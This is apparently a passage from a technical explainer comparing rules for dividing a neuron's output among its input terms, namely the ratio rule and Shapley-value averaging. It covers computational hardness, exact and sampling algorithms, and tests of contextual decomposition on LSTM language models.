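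Jin and colleagues instead replace the surrounding words with others that a language model suggests, record the value of γ for each version, and average f(β + γ) - f(γ) over these values. This is leave-one-out averaged over many contexts. For a tanh unit with β = 2, suppose the sampled values of γ are -1, 0 and 1. The differences are 1.523, 0.964 and 0.233, and their average is 0.907, whatever the value of γ in the original sentence. In practice, they replace only a limited number of neighbouring words, so the rest of the sentence can still affect the score.

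Sampling also changes what the score means, because it averages over contexts. A word such as "not" can matter a great deal in one sentence and little in most others, so the average is the wrong number for explaining that one sentence. However, sampling takes the values of γ from plausible text, whereas the permutation-averaged rule for two parts always includes the case γ = 0, which may never occur.

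### What do current tools for transformers use?

Most of a transformer's neurons are in its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, and these neurons have too many terms for exact averaging. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the ratio rule in *ADAG*, an automated system that finds the neurons behind a language model's answer, groups them and describes what each group does. They ran it on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B.

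To score the neurons, Arora and colleagues run the model normally and change only the backward pass, using RelP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation from 2025. RelP treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant that reproduces the function's output on that input. If the function turned S into f(S), the constant is f(S)/S. Llama's activation function is SiLU, z × sigmoid(z), which is zero at zero, so RelP's treatment of it is exactly the ratio rule. A neuron's score is its activation times the slope of the output in this modified model. The output is the sum of the scores of the five most likely next tokens. The neuron stays in the analysis if its score exceeds a threshold, by default 0.5% of that sum.

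For terms 2 and -0.5, SiLU outputs 1.226. The ratio rule divides this into 1.635 and -0.409, and averaging divides it into 1.588 and -0.362, which is a small difference. The difference is much larger when a neuron's output is close to zero because its terms cancel. With terms 5 and -10, the output is -0.033. The ratio rule gives 0.033 and -0.067, while averaging gives 2.47 and -2.50. The ratio rule's small values for nearly silent neurons may help a system that looks for the few neurons behind an answer, but they also cause it to ignore terms whose only effect was to keep a neuron off.

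A neuron in Llama also multiplies the output of SiLU by a second sum. ADAG's backward pass halves the slope at such products. Without the halving, gradient times input would give the whole product to each factor, so for 3 × 2 = 6 each would get 6, for a total of 12. With it, each gets 3. The permutation-averaged rule gives the same result, because with a baseline of zero either factor alone produces zero, so the whole product is a joint effect and is split equally. Within a single neuron, ADAG therefore matches the permutation-averaged rule at the product but uses the ratio rule at the activation function.

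ADAG uses the procedure that performed best in the same group's earlier study of sparse neuron circuits in Llama. Park and colleagues' 2025 method for self-driving cars also uses fixed ratios, while *Circuit Tracing* avoids the choice by dividing only pre-activations. These examples show that the ratio rule is in current use at MLP units, but they are too few to show that it is standard. The rule is appealing in practice because, once the constants are fixed, a single backward pass through the modified model scores every neuron. ADAG doesn't depend on the rule, since its later steps accept scores from any circuit-tracing method.

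## What does exact averaging cost, and how can it be approximated?

Exact averaging over sets needs only 16 values of f for a unit with 4 terms. With 20 terms, there are about 2.4 quintillion orderings but only 1,048,576 sets. Computing a million values of tanh takes a fraction of a second, so exact averaging is practical. But for a neuron with 4,096 inputs, the number of sets has 1,234 digits, so exact averaging is impractical.

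Contextual decomposition computes the average exactly because its units never have more than four terms. The LSTM that Murdoch and colleagues trained on film reviews had 168 units of each kind. For each word, the method divides each output from three groups of these units among at most four terms, then divides the tanh of each of 168 memory values between two terms. This requires computing f at most 8,736 times per word, or fewer than half a million times for the longest reviews, which had 52 words.

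Larger units need another approach. Grouping the terms saves work but changes the shares, so we look for a way to compute or approximate the original shares without going through every set.

### Why no fast method is known for every unit

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The hardness results below show that a fast exact method for Shapley values would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems for which none is known.

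The simplest case is a step unit, which corresponds to a weighted voting game. If all the terms are positive, a term has a nonzero share only if some set of the others sums to less than the threshold but reaches it when the term is added. Even deciding whether such a set exists is hard when the terms are large whole numbers.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to prove that Shapley values are hard to compute for neural networks whose absent inputs take fixed baseline values. The proof turns any voting game into a network of sigmoid units in which a player's Shapley value exceeds a certain number only if that player's vote can matter. A fast way to compute Shapley values for all such networks would therefore also solve the voting problem.

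This argument needs only a single sigmoid unit, so the difficulty doesn't come from having many layers. If the votes are whole numbers, we can put the threshold halfway between two consecutive whole numbers and multiply everything by a large constant, which makes the sigmoid so steep that it is almost a step. A term that never matters then has a share very close to zero, and every other term's share is larger by a known margin. Marzouk and colleagues also prove hardness for recurrent networks with ReLU units, but these networks end in a yes-or-no threshold, so this is again a result about steps. The problem is easy for linear regression, where each term is its own share.

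An earlier and better-known theorem covers SHAP scores, which are Shapley values for the input features of a whole model. These scores come from a different game, in which the model's output is averaged over the values an absent feature might take, instead of that feature being set to zero. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved that if the features are independent, computing the scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. For logistic regression, which is a single sigmoid unit, that average is #P-hard to compute even if every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. (A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.) The theorem does not cover a unit whose absent terms are set to zero, so the voting argument is the relevant one for that game.

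The result closest to a ReLU unit comes from research on bankruptcy. Yamazaki and Matsui (2025), in *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games*, consider an estate that is too small to pay all the creditors. A coalition of creditors is worth whatever remains after everyone else has received their full claim, or zero if nothing remains. This equals

max(0, sum of the coalition's claims - shortfall),

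where the shortfall is the total of all the claims minus the estate. The game is therefore a ReLU unit with positive terms (the claims) and a negative bias (minus the shortfall) that is present from the start. The estate is the unit's output.

Yamazaki and Matsui prove that a yes-or-no question about the shares is NP-complete, by linking it to the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. Suppose the terms are 2, 4, 6 and 1, and the bias is -7. The 1 raises the output by 1 if the terms before it sum to more than 6, and otherwise adds nothing. If the terms before it sum to P in one ordering, they sum to 12 - P in the reverse ordering, so exactly one of these sums is more than 6 unless both equal 6. The share of the 1 is therefore exactly 1/2 if no set of the other terms sums to 6. Here two sets do, the 6 alone and the 2 and 4 together, which lowers the share to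 5/12. With terms 2, 2, 6 and 1 and a bias of -6, the first three terms can't be split equally, and the share of the 1 is exactly 1/2. A fast way to tell whether the share is below 1/2 could therefore be used to tell quickly whether any given list of whole numbers can be split equally.

The theorem covers only positive terms, but allowing negative terms can't make the general problem easier, because it would still include the positive cases. More importantly, the differences involved are too small to matter when interpreting a neuron. If the 1 joins 40 other terms, and there is only one way to split these into two groups of 20 with equal sums, its share is less than a trillionth below 1/2. The proof rules out a fast exact method that works for all units (unless the whole family of hard problems is easy), but not a fast method that is accurate to several decimal places.

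*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that restricting the values of weights and activations can make exact SHAP scores easier to compute. In binarised networks, where both take only two values, the computation takes polynomial time if the network's width is fixed, however many layers or inputs it has. In a single unit of this kind, every term has the same size, so the sum of n terms can take only n + 1 values.

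### Counting sums

When the terms are small whole numbers, many sets have the same sum and we can count them together. To find the share of yk, let c(w, t) be the number of sets of t other terms that sum to w. We start with the empty set, so c(0, 0) = 1, and bring in the other terms one at a time. Each new term yj can join any set already counted, so we add the old c(w - yj, t - 1) to c(w, t). At the end,

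share of yk = Σ over t and w of [t!(n - t - 1)!/n!] × c(w, t) × [f(w + yk) - f(w)].

Suppose a unit has 100 terms, all whole numbers from -10 to 10. There are at most 2,001 possible sums and 100 possible set sizes, so the table has about 200,000 entries. Filling it takes fewer than 20 million additions for each share, whereas the other 99 terms can form about 6 × 10^29 sets.

Yamazaki and Matsui give this method for their ReLU game, where the work for each term grows with n² times the unit's output. They derive it by treating the ReLU as a sum of step units. With terms 2, 4, 6 and 1 and a bias of -7, for example, the output is the sum of six step units, which fire when the terms total at least 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 respectively. Each term's share of the ReLU's output is then the sum of its shares of the step units' outputs. The counting also works for any f and for negative whole numbers.

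The terms in real neurons are rarely whole numbers, but we can round them to a grid. Rounding 100 terms to the nearest 0.001 changes any share in a tanh unit by less than 0.1, and usually by much less because the rounding errors partly cancel. If the terms lie between -1 and 1, computing each share then takes about two billion additions. Each further decimal place multiplies the work by ten. This is consistent with the hardness results, because the hard cases have terms with many digits.

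Another exact method builds up the shares from smaller units. In a random ordering, each term is equally likely to come last. If yk comes last, it adds f(S) - f(S - yk). If another term comes last, yk gets on average the share that it would have in a unit without that term. So

share of yk = (1/n) × [f(S) - f(S - yk) + Σ over j ≠ k of (share of yk without yj)].

Li and Cui's ReLU unit has terms -1, 4 and -3 and a bias of -1. The 4 adds nothing if it comes last. Its average share is 3/2 if the -1 term comes last and 5/2 if the -3 comes last. Each term is last equally often, so the 4's share in the full unit is (0 + 3/2 + 5/2)/3 = 4/3.

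Barry O'Neill proposed this recursion for bankruptcy in 1982. When all the terms are positive, it can skip every subset of a set that leaves the unit silent, because those subsets leave it silent too. Yamazaki and Matsui add a version that skips sets whose sum is no larger than the unit's output. O'Neill's version is better when the output is less than half the sum of the terms, and theirs is better when it is more. When the output is near half the sum, both still visit about half of all the sets. O'Neill's shortcut fails with negative terms, because a set that leaves the unit silent can have a subset that activates it. For example, the 4 and the -3 together leave Li and Cui's unit silent, but the 4 alone activates it.

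### Sampling orderings

For most units, the simplest approach is to draw M random orderings and average each term's marginal differences across them. Each ordering requires n + 1 evaluations of f and gives a marginal difference for every term. The estimates are correct on average, and they always sum to f(S) - f(0) because the differences telescope within each ordering.

With M random orderings, the typical error of an estimated share is the standard deviation of the marginal difference divided by √M. That standard deviation is 1.37 for the 4 in Li and Cui's unit, so a hundred orderings give a typical error of 0.14 and 10,000 give 0.014. Each further decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many orderings.

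The number of orderings needn't grow with the number of terms. For tanh, the sigmoid and ReLU, the marginal difference of a term y always lies between 0 and y. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then implies that 738 orderings are enough to estimate a share to within 5% of the size of its term, with 95% probability. For a neuron with 4,096 terms, this takes about three million values of f, whereas the ratio rule needs two.

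An error that is small relative to a term can be large relative to that term's share. Yamazaki and Matsui bound the error as a fraction of the share. In their ReLU game with n terms, a term no larger than the output adds its full value whenever it comes last, so its share is at least 1/n of its value. With 20 terms, estimating such a share to within 5% with 95% probability needs about 295,000 orderings, and this number grows as n². But if the output is at least half the sum of the terms, every share is at least half its term, and about 2,950 orderings are enough for any number of terms. Shares are therefore much harder to estimate accurately for a barely active unit than for a strongly active one.

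Using each ordering together with its reverse can help a lot or not at all, depending on f and the terms. If the terms before yk sum to P in one ordering, they sum to S - yk - P in the reverse, so these two sums average (S - yk)/2. If f is quadratic, the marginal difference is linear in P, so a single pair of orderings gives the exact share. Yamazaki and Matsui prove that one pair is also enough for a ReLU with positive terms and a bias of exactly minus half their sum. But with tanh and terms that sum to zero, the reverse ordering always gives yk the same marginal difference as the original, so computing it doesn't improve the estimate.

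### Including each term with probability q

We can also replace the average over orderings with an integral. Give each term a random arrival time between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and add the terms as they arrive. All orderings are equally likely. If yk arrives at time q, each other term has already arrived with probability q. The share is therefore

share of yk = ∫ E[f(P + yk) - f(P)] dq, with q from 0 to 1,

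where P is the sum of a random set that includes each other term with probability q, and E is the average over these sets. For tanh with terms 2 and -0.5, the average marginal difference of the 2 is 0.964 + 0.403q, because the -0.5 is present with probability q. Averaging over q gives 1.166, as before.

The average inside the integral is a polynomial in q of degree at most n - 1, so its values at n different points determine the share exactly. Van den Broeck and colleagues use a similar step in their proof. Computing the average at even one point is the hard part, because in principle it still involves every set.

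When there are many terms of similar size, P is approximately normal, with mean q(S - yk) and variance q(1 - q) times the sum of the squares of the other terms. If f is a step or a ReLU, its average over a normal distribution has a simple formula. That leaves only the integral over q, which can usually be approximated with a few values of q. Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, a method for whole networks, also uses normal approximations.

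In *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games*, Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2021) apply such methods to groups of classifiers that vote on a label, which is the same game as a step unit, and compare the running times of several existing approximations. One normal approximation takes time proportional to n for all the players together, but has no guaranteed error bound. Another treats each coalition size separately and takes time proportional to n², but has a bound. A third calculates the values of the large players explicitly and uses the normal approximation only for the small ones. This should suit neurons in which a few terms dominate, because a sum containing one very large term isn't close to normal.

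When the terms are tiny, the spread of P can become negligible, and the shares approach those of the ratio rule, as they do when we cut each term into smaller and smaller pieces. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) show the corresponding effect in *OperatorSHAP* for networks that simulate physical systems. As they divide the input more finely, from 32 points to 128, the Shapley values approach the Aumann-Shapley value, which for a single unit is the ratio rule.

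For the ratio rule to agree with permutation averaging, the sum of the squared terms must also be small, however many terms there are. Suppose a ReLU unit without a bias has 505 terms of 0.1 and 495 terms of -0.1, so its output is 1. Halfway through a random ordering, the partial sum has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.6, so the unit is often off. The normal approximation gives each positive term a share of about 0.066 and each negative term about -0.065, while the ratio rule gives them 0.1 and -0.1. Neurons in language models have thousands of terms of both signs, so we can't assume that the two rules agree there.

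### Li and Cui's formula for ReLU

Li and Cui avoid the integral over q by using one normal distribution for the partial sums at all stages of the ordering. For a ReLU unit with a bias b, their formula is

μ = S/2, σ² = (y1² + ... + yn²)/6 + S²/12,

share of yk ≈ Φ((μ + b)/σ) × (yk + b/n),

where S leaves out the bias and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The 1/6 is the average of q(1 - q), and the 1/12 is the variance of q. The factor Φ estimates how often the unit is on, and the other factor is the term plus an equal part of the bias.

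For terms -1, 4 and -3 and a bias of -1, S is 0, σ is 2.08 and Φ is 0.315. The results are as follows:

| Method | Share of -1 | Share of 4 | Share of -3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, bias first | -0.17 | 1.33 | -1.17 | 0 |
| Li and Cui's formula | -0.42 | 1.16 | -1.05 | -0.32 |
| Same formula without b/n | -0.32 | 1.26 | -0.95 | 0 |
| Normal approximation at each q | about -0.3 | about 1.3 | about -1.0 | about 0 |

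The formula gives the right signs and order, but it more than doubles the share of the -1, and the shares no longer sum to the unit's output of 0. In general, the shares sum to Φ × (S + b), the approximation to ReLU that Li and Cui use as their new activation function.

Three terms are a severe test for a normal approximation, but some of the errors remain with any number of terms. With ten terms of 1 and a bias of -5, the output is 5, so by symmetry each share must be 1/2. The formula gives 1/4, and it would still give half the correct share with a thousand terms of 1 and a bias of -500. The error comes from b/n. The factor Φ already includes the effect of the bias on how often the unit is on, so spreading the bias over the terms counts it twice. Without b/n, the formula gives exactly 1/2.

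The shape of the distribution causes a smaller error. With ten terms of 1 and no bias, the unit is always on and each share is 1, but the formula gives 0.94, and its result rises only to 0.96 with more terms. The sum of many equal positive terms, stopped at a random point in the ordering, is spread evenly between 0 and S instead of following a bell curve. Using a separate normal distribution for each q avoids this problem.

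The formula also removes much of the difference between averaging and the ratio rule. Φ is the same for every term, so the shares are proportional to yk + b/n. In the exact calculation, the 4 gets 1/3 of its own value and the -1 only 1/6, because the unit is on more often when the 4 is present, an effect the formula can't represent.

When Li and Cui explain a whole network, they rescale the shares so that they sum to the amount assigned to the neuron. Φ then cancels, which leaves

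(yk + b/n)/(S + b) × the amount assigned to the neuron.

This is the ratio rule, with the bias spread equally over the terms. They estimate Shapley values at the output layer by sampling 1,000 random paths, and apply the ratio rule at every layer below. Their pictures of which pixels matter for each digit are therefore mostly evidence about the ratio rule.

### What recent exact methods offer a single unit

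Several papers from 2025 and 2026 give methods for computing Shapley values exactly, or to a guaranteed precision, for models with a suitable structure. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) covers models such as support vector machines when their output is a weighted sum of products with one factor per feature. An absent feature contributes a factor of 1. The time needed to compute all the Shapley values grows with the square of the number of features.

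An exponential function has this structure, since e^(y1 + y2) = e^y1 × e^y2, and leaving out a term replaces its factor with e^0 = 1. The average over random sets is then a product too, so if f(z) = e^z,

share of yk = (e^yk - 1) × ∫ Π over j ≠ k of (1 - q + q e^yj) dq.

With terms 2 and -0.5, the share of the 2 is 6.389 × 0.803 = 5.13, the same as the average over the two orders. A weighted sum of exponentials, such as a Fourier series, can closely approximate tanh over a limited range. Because shares are additive, we can compute them exactly for each exponential and then combine them.

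*QuadraSHAP* (2026) makes such calculations much faster for product models. It needs five or six evaluation points for an error of one in a million. On an ordinary processor, it took at most 0.3 seconds to explain a model with 1,000 to 5,000 features. The earlier exact method took 79 seconds for 1,000 features and failed to finish within five minutes for 2,000. These times are for kernel methods. For a neuron, the work would also depend on the number of exponentials in the fit, which grows with the range of the partial sums and the sharpness of the bend in f.

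Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2025), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, replace the model with one that is linear in each input when the others are fixed. Scaling the other inputs by t then gives the average output from including each of them with probability t. If there are n inputs, evaluating the replacement model at n values of t, with the chosen input present and then absent, gives that input's exact Shapley value for the replacement model. On artificial functions of this kind with 50 inputs, the method took 20 milliseconds, compared with 447 for a sampling method.

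A tanh unit doesn't have this property. Scaling the -0.5 by one half gives the 2 a marginal difference of 1.186, but the average with and without the -0.5 is 1.166. We would first have to replace the unit with an approximation that has the property. Heidari and colleagues prove that if the approximation is within ε of the true value for every coalition, each Shapley value is within 2ε. The same bound applies to a fit by exponentials. Heidari and colleagues' method stores the replacement model as a tensor network, which is a chain or tree of tables, and is fast only if the tables stay small. For a unit with whole-number terms, a chain that passes along the running sum is exact, and the size of its tables is the number of different sums. The method is then much like the counting method.

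*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a lower and an upper bound for each Shapley value and narrows the gap until it closes. The method divides the coalitions into branches, according to which players are fixed as present or absent, and bounds the marginal difference within each branch. If a branch fixes s players, r of them present, its total weight is 1 / ((s + 1) × C(s, r)), where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r players from s. A branch needs no further splitting once its bounds meet.

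For a single ReLU unit, the bounds are easy to find by hand. In Li and Cui's example, the marginal difference of the 4 is always between 0 and 3, so its share is too. Splitting on the -3 gives two branches, each with weight 1/2. If the -3 is present, the 4 never switches the unit on, so this branch contributes 0. If the -3 is absent, the 4 adds between 2 and 3, so the share is between 1 and 1.5. Splitting the second branch on the -1 gives a difference of 3 with weight 1/3 and a difference of 2 with weight 1/6, for an exact share of 4/3. In a larger unit, one split can give the marginal difference for a huge number of sets, because a ReLU that stays on or off throughout a branch has a constant marginal difference there.

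Boetius and colleagues tested the method on whole networks. It found exact values for data with up to 25 features and, in 34 seconds, for one image divided into 64 patches. Listing every coalition was faster for up to about 20 features but ran out of memory above that. On the same data, the method took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for a tanh network, because a tanh curve has no perfectly straight stretches and so fewer branches close early. Bounds within 10% of the network's output took less than 20 seconds for both. The method failed altogether on three data sets with fewer than 60 features, and in the worst case its running time still doubles with every added feature.

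## How is the rule used in LSTMs, and what have tests of it found?

Murdoch and colleagues use the permutation-averaged rule as one part of contextual decomposition, a method that measures how much a chosen phrase contributed to an LSTM's prediction. Most published evidence about the rule in language networks comes from tests of contextual decomposition and methods derived from it.

### One step of contextual decomposition

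Besides its running memory, the cell state c, an LSTM passes an output h from each step to the next. For each new word, every unit computes four values from the word, the previous h and a bias. Three of them are gates, which are sigmoids and so lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate i sets how much new material to add, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory to pass on. The fourth value, g, is the new material itself, computed with tanh. The unit then calculates

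new c = f × old c + i × g

new h = o × tanh(new c).

Contextual decomposition repeats this calculation but writes each c and h as the sum of a phrase part and a remainder, which both start at zero. Each gate therefore adds up a phrase term, a remainder term and a bias. The current word's term is added to the phrase term if the word is in the phrase, and to the remainder term otherwise.

Suppose the old memory is 0.6, made up of 1 from the phrase and -0.4 from the remainder. The forget gate, the input gate and g each receive 2 from the phrase and -0.5 from the remainder. The gates have a bias of zero, and g has a bias of 0.5. The rule adds the bias first and averages the contributions of the other two terms over both orders. Each gate's output of 0.818 then divides into 0.410 for the phrase, -0.093 for the remainder and 0.5 for the bias, which is assigned the sigmoid's value at zero. The output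 of g, 0.964, divides into 0.744 for the phrase, -0.242 for the remainder and 0.462 for the bias.

The next step is to multiply out the products. For i × g there are nine:

| Part of i | × phrase part of g (0.744) | × remainder part of g (-0.242) | × bias part of g (0.462) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase (0.410) | 0.305 | -0.099 | 0.190 |
| Remainder (-0.093) | -0.069 | 0.023 | -0.043 |
| Bias (0.5) | 0.372 | -0.121 | 0.231 |

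Murdoch and colleagues credit the phrase with a product if both factors come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other from a bias. Here those products are 0.305, 0.190 and 0.372, which sum to 0.867. The other six products, including the one between the two biases, go to the remainder and sum to -0.079. The same principle applies to f × old c. The phrase's old memory of 1, multiplied by the phrase and bias parts of the gate, gives the phrase 0.910, and the other products give the remainder -0.420.

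The new memory, 1.279, is the sum of 1.778 from the phrase and -0.499 from the remainder. Averaging over two orders divides its tanh, 0.856, into 1.131 and -0.275. Murdoch and colleagues then multiply both parts by the whole output gate, because they found that dividing the gate too didn't improve the results. If the gate is 0.5, the new h of 0.428 consists of 0.565 from the phrase and -0.137 from the remainder, and these parts go into the calculation for the next word.

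After the last word, the network multiplies h by a set of weights for each possible answer. The phrase's score is the phrase's part of h multiplied by these weights. Since the network's last step is a logistic regression on h, Murdoch and colleagues interpret the score as they would a logistic-regression coefficient.

### Which choices belong to the averaging rule?

The averaging rule divides the outputs of f, i, g and the final tanh, but it doesn't determine which products count as the phrase's. Jumelet and colleagues made that choice adjustable in their generalised version of the method. They count fifteen products per step, six from f × old c and nine from i × g. The 2018 version assigns five of the fifteen to the phrase.

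Jumelet and colleagues also count towards the phrase's contribution the products in which the remainder supplies the gate and the phrase supplies what passes through it. They add the product of the two biases if the current word belongs to the phrase. The first addition matters in a sentence such as "The boys near the car greet", where the subject determines the form of the verb, but the words in between affect when the network needs that information. The 2018 version would discard the subject's information whenever those words control the gate.

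The example shows how much each choice can matter. In every row below, the bias comes first and the new memory is 1.279:

| Rule for dividing f, i and g | Products credited to the phrase | Phrase's part of the new memory |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 2018 version | 1.778 |
| Averaged | Generalised version | 1.847 |
| Averaged | Generalised version, without products involving a bias | 0.554 |
| Averaged | 2018 version, plus half of each product of phrase and remainder | 1.565 |
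| Ratio rule | 2018 version | 1.737 |
| Phrase before remainder | 2018 version | 1.519 |

Replacing the averaging changes the phrase's part by at most 0.26, while changing the set of products can change it by 1.29. The sizes of these changes depend on the numbers used, but a good or bad result for contextual decomposition could clearly come from either the averaging or the set of products.

The fourth row splits each mixed product equally, as the Shapley value would. Neither version of contextual decomposition does this, so the method is only partly based on Shapley values, even within a single step.

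### The tests of 2018

Murdoch and colleagues trained one LSTM on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and another on Yelp reviews. The networks labelled 87.2% and 95.4% of reviews correctly as positive or negative. The first test asked whether the scores of single words resembled the coefficients of a logistic regression trained on the same task. The correlations were as follows:

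| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 |
| Leave-one-out, applied to words | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Murdoch and Szlam's scores, in reading order | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 |

Contextual decomposition came first on SST, narrowly ahead of integrated gradients. On Yelp it came second to the older scores of Murdoch and Szlam, which take the words in a fixed order. The Yelp figures cover only a random sample of reviews with at most 40 words, although the average review is 160 words long.

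Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) reject this test in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* because the linear model ignores word order and context, while the LSTM can use both. An accurate account of what the LSTM does with a word might therefore differ from the word's linear coefficient. This is a strong reason not to treat a correlation of 0.76 as a measure of accuracy, though a correlation near zero would still have been a bad sign.

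The next test used phrases that contain a smaller phrase of the opposite sentiment. For example, "used to be my favorite" is negative, but "favorite" has a coefficient in the 93rd percentile. The other methods scored the word as neutral or negative, while contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues then searched the Yelp data for such phrases of up to five words. The other methods gave positive and negative subphrases nearly identical distributions of scores, whereas contextual decomposition separated them clearly.

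They repeated the test on longer passages, using SST's phrase labels. They chose reviews in which a passage making up between a third and two thirds of the text had the opposite label to the whole review. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how well each method separated positive passages from negative ones. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. Murdoch and Szlam's method got 0 because it tended to give negative passages higher scores than positive ones.

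These two tests judge a word's score by what the word means elsewhere, not by what it did in the sentence. The network reads "favorite" after "used to be", so a low score may correctly describe the word's effect there but still count as a mistake. Contextual decomposition has an advantage by design, because it assigns most products that mix "favorite" with the earlier words to the remainder. It would do this under any rule for dividing the gates, so the result is probably due more to how the products are assigned than to the averaging.

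The last main test concerned negation. Murdoch and colleagues collected short phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". To measure what the combination adds, they scored each whole phrase, then subtracted the scores of the negating word and of what it negated. With contextual decomposition, the differences for positive and negative negations fell at opposite ends of the range. With leave-one-out, the only other method in the comparison that can produce such differences, the two groups overlapped around zero. Contextual decomposition can produce a difference because it runs separately for each phrase and regroups the terms each time. If it divided one fixed total among all the words, a phrase's score would be the sum of its words' scores, and the difference would be zero.

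*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) describes an experiment in which eleven people saw explanations from two models, one damaged by randomising some of its weights, and had to pick the more accurate model. On SST, people beat chance only with contextual decomposition or its hierarchical extension, which arranges phrases in a tree. The difference between these two methods wasn't significant. The 2021 review refers readers to the 2018 averaging formula for tanh and sigmoid units, so the comparison provides little evidence about the formula itself.

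### What the method found in language models

Jumelet and colleagues applied the generalised version to a language model with two LSTM layers of 650 units each, trained on Wikipedia. Their harder sentences for testing singular and plural verbs put a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The boys near the car greet". These are the percentages of correct choices for the full model and for two parts of its score, with averaging over all orderings:

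| Subject | Second noun | Full model | Subject's part only | Biases' part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% |
| singular | plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% |
| plural | singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0% |
| plural | plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% |

The subject's contribution alone always favours the right verb when the subject is plural. When both nouns are singular, it does worse than the full model, so some of the support for a singular verb comes from elsewhere. The biases' contribution favours the singular almost regardless of the sentence. As in the simplest sentences, the singular seems to be the default, and the model needs evidence from the subject to predict a plural verb. Word frequency doesn't explain this default, because the plural forms of these verbs were more than five times as common in the training text.

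The default describes how the model reaches its answers, and you couldn't infer it from the answers alone. When the two nouns differ in number, the full model is right slightly more often with plural subjects. The claim that the model uses a default therefore depends on whether the decomposition correctly measures how much the biases contributed.

For pronouns, the model's behaviour is more direct evidence of a default. In sentences about two people with unambiguous descriptions such as "bride" or "father", the full model preferred "he" to "she" in 1.2% of cases if both were women and in 100% if both were men. When the descriptions were jobs stereotypically held by women, it preferred "he" in 84.6% of cases. In the decomposition, this masculine default has more than one source. The last layer has a bias of 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", but even without that bias, the part due to the gates'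 biases favoured "he" in 92.2% of the sentences about two women. Here the default matches the training text, where "he" was nearly four times as common as "she".

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, used the method to measure how strongly two words depend on each other. They subtract the two words' separate parts from their joint part, then divide the size of the result by the size of the joint part. A value of zero means the words contribute independently. In an English language model with 400 units, the value generally fell as words became more distant in the sentence's grammatical structure, even among pairs the same number of words apart. The network had therefore learned something about grammar, although it reads only left to right.

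Saphra and Lopez also trained LSTMs on artificial sequences in which one symbol predicts another some distance later, as "either" predicts "or". The networks learned this long-range rule faster if the span between the two symbols was already familiar. But they did worse when an unfamiliar span separated the symbols, and the first symbol had become highly dependent on the familiar span. Saphra and Lopez conclude that LSTMs build long patterns out of short ones.

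### Extending the method to attention

Attention lets a network draw directly on any earlier position in a text. It gives each position a score and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Kersten, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, extended the generalised version to a network that combines LSTM layers with a single attention mechanism. They kept the averaging in the LSTM layers, but not at softmax or at layer normalisation, an operation that rescales a whole layer to a standard spread. At both they put the phrase first. At softmax, for example,

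phrase's part = softmax(phrase part of the scores),

and the remainder gets the difference from the actual weights.

Under these formulas, the phrase's parts of the softmax weights sum to 1, because softmax weights always do, and the remainder's parts sum to 0. Even a phrase with no effect on the scores of two positions would be credited with 0.5 of the attention to each, whereas the averaged rule would give it nothing. Layer normalisation divides the phrase's part by that part's own spread, so making the part a hundred times smaller leaves the phrase's share unchanged. Subtracting the layer's bias, as Kersten and colleagues do, doesn't change this.

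To test the result, they trained English and Dutch models with and without attention. They counted how often the subject's score was higher for the verb form that matches it than for the form that doesn't. These are the figures for the simplest sentences, such as "The boy greets":

| Model | Singular: model correct | Singular: subject's score correct | Plural: model correct | Plural: subject's score correct |
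|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, LSTM only | 92.7% | 93.3% | 96.3% | 35.7% |
| English, with attention | 94.0% | 93.3% | 99.3% | 11.7% |
| Dutch, LSTM only | 99.2% | 65.4% | 94.4% | 58.6% |
| Dutch, with attention | 92.1% | 77.8% | 94.0% | 25.9% |

The English model with attention almost always chose the right plural verb, but the plural subject usually received more credit for the wrong verb than for the right one. In longer sentences such as "The boy thinks that the mothers at the car miss", the share of cases in which the plural subject received more credit for the right verb fell to between 2% and 5%, compared with between 51% and 68% for the English LSTM.

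A singular default like the one Jumelet and colleagues found could produce this pattern, but Kersten and colleagues saw no such bias in their models' answers and did not identify the cause. The rules at softmax and layer normalisation are an obvious possible cause, because scores for plural subjects were worse with attention in nearly every type of sentence. They can't be the whole explanation, since the English LSTM has neither operation and still did badly on the simplest plural sentences.

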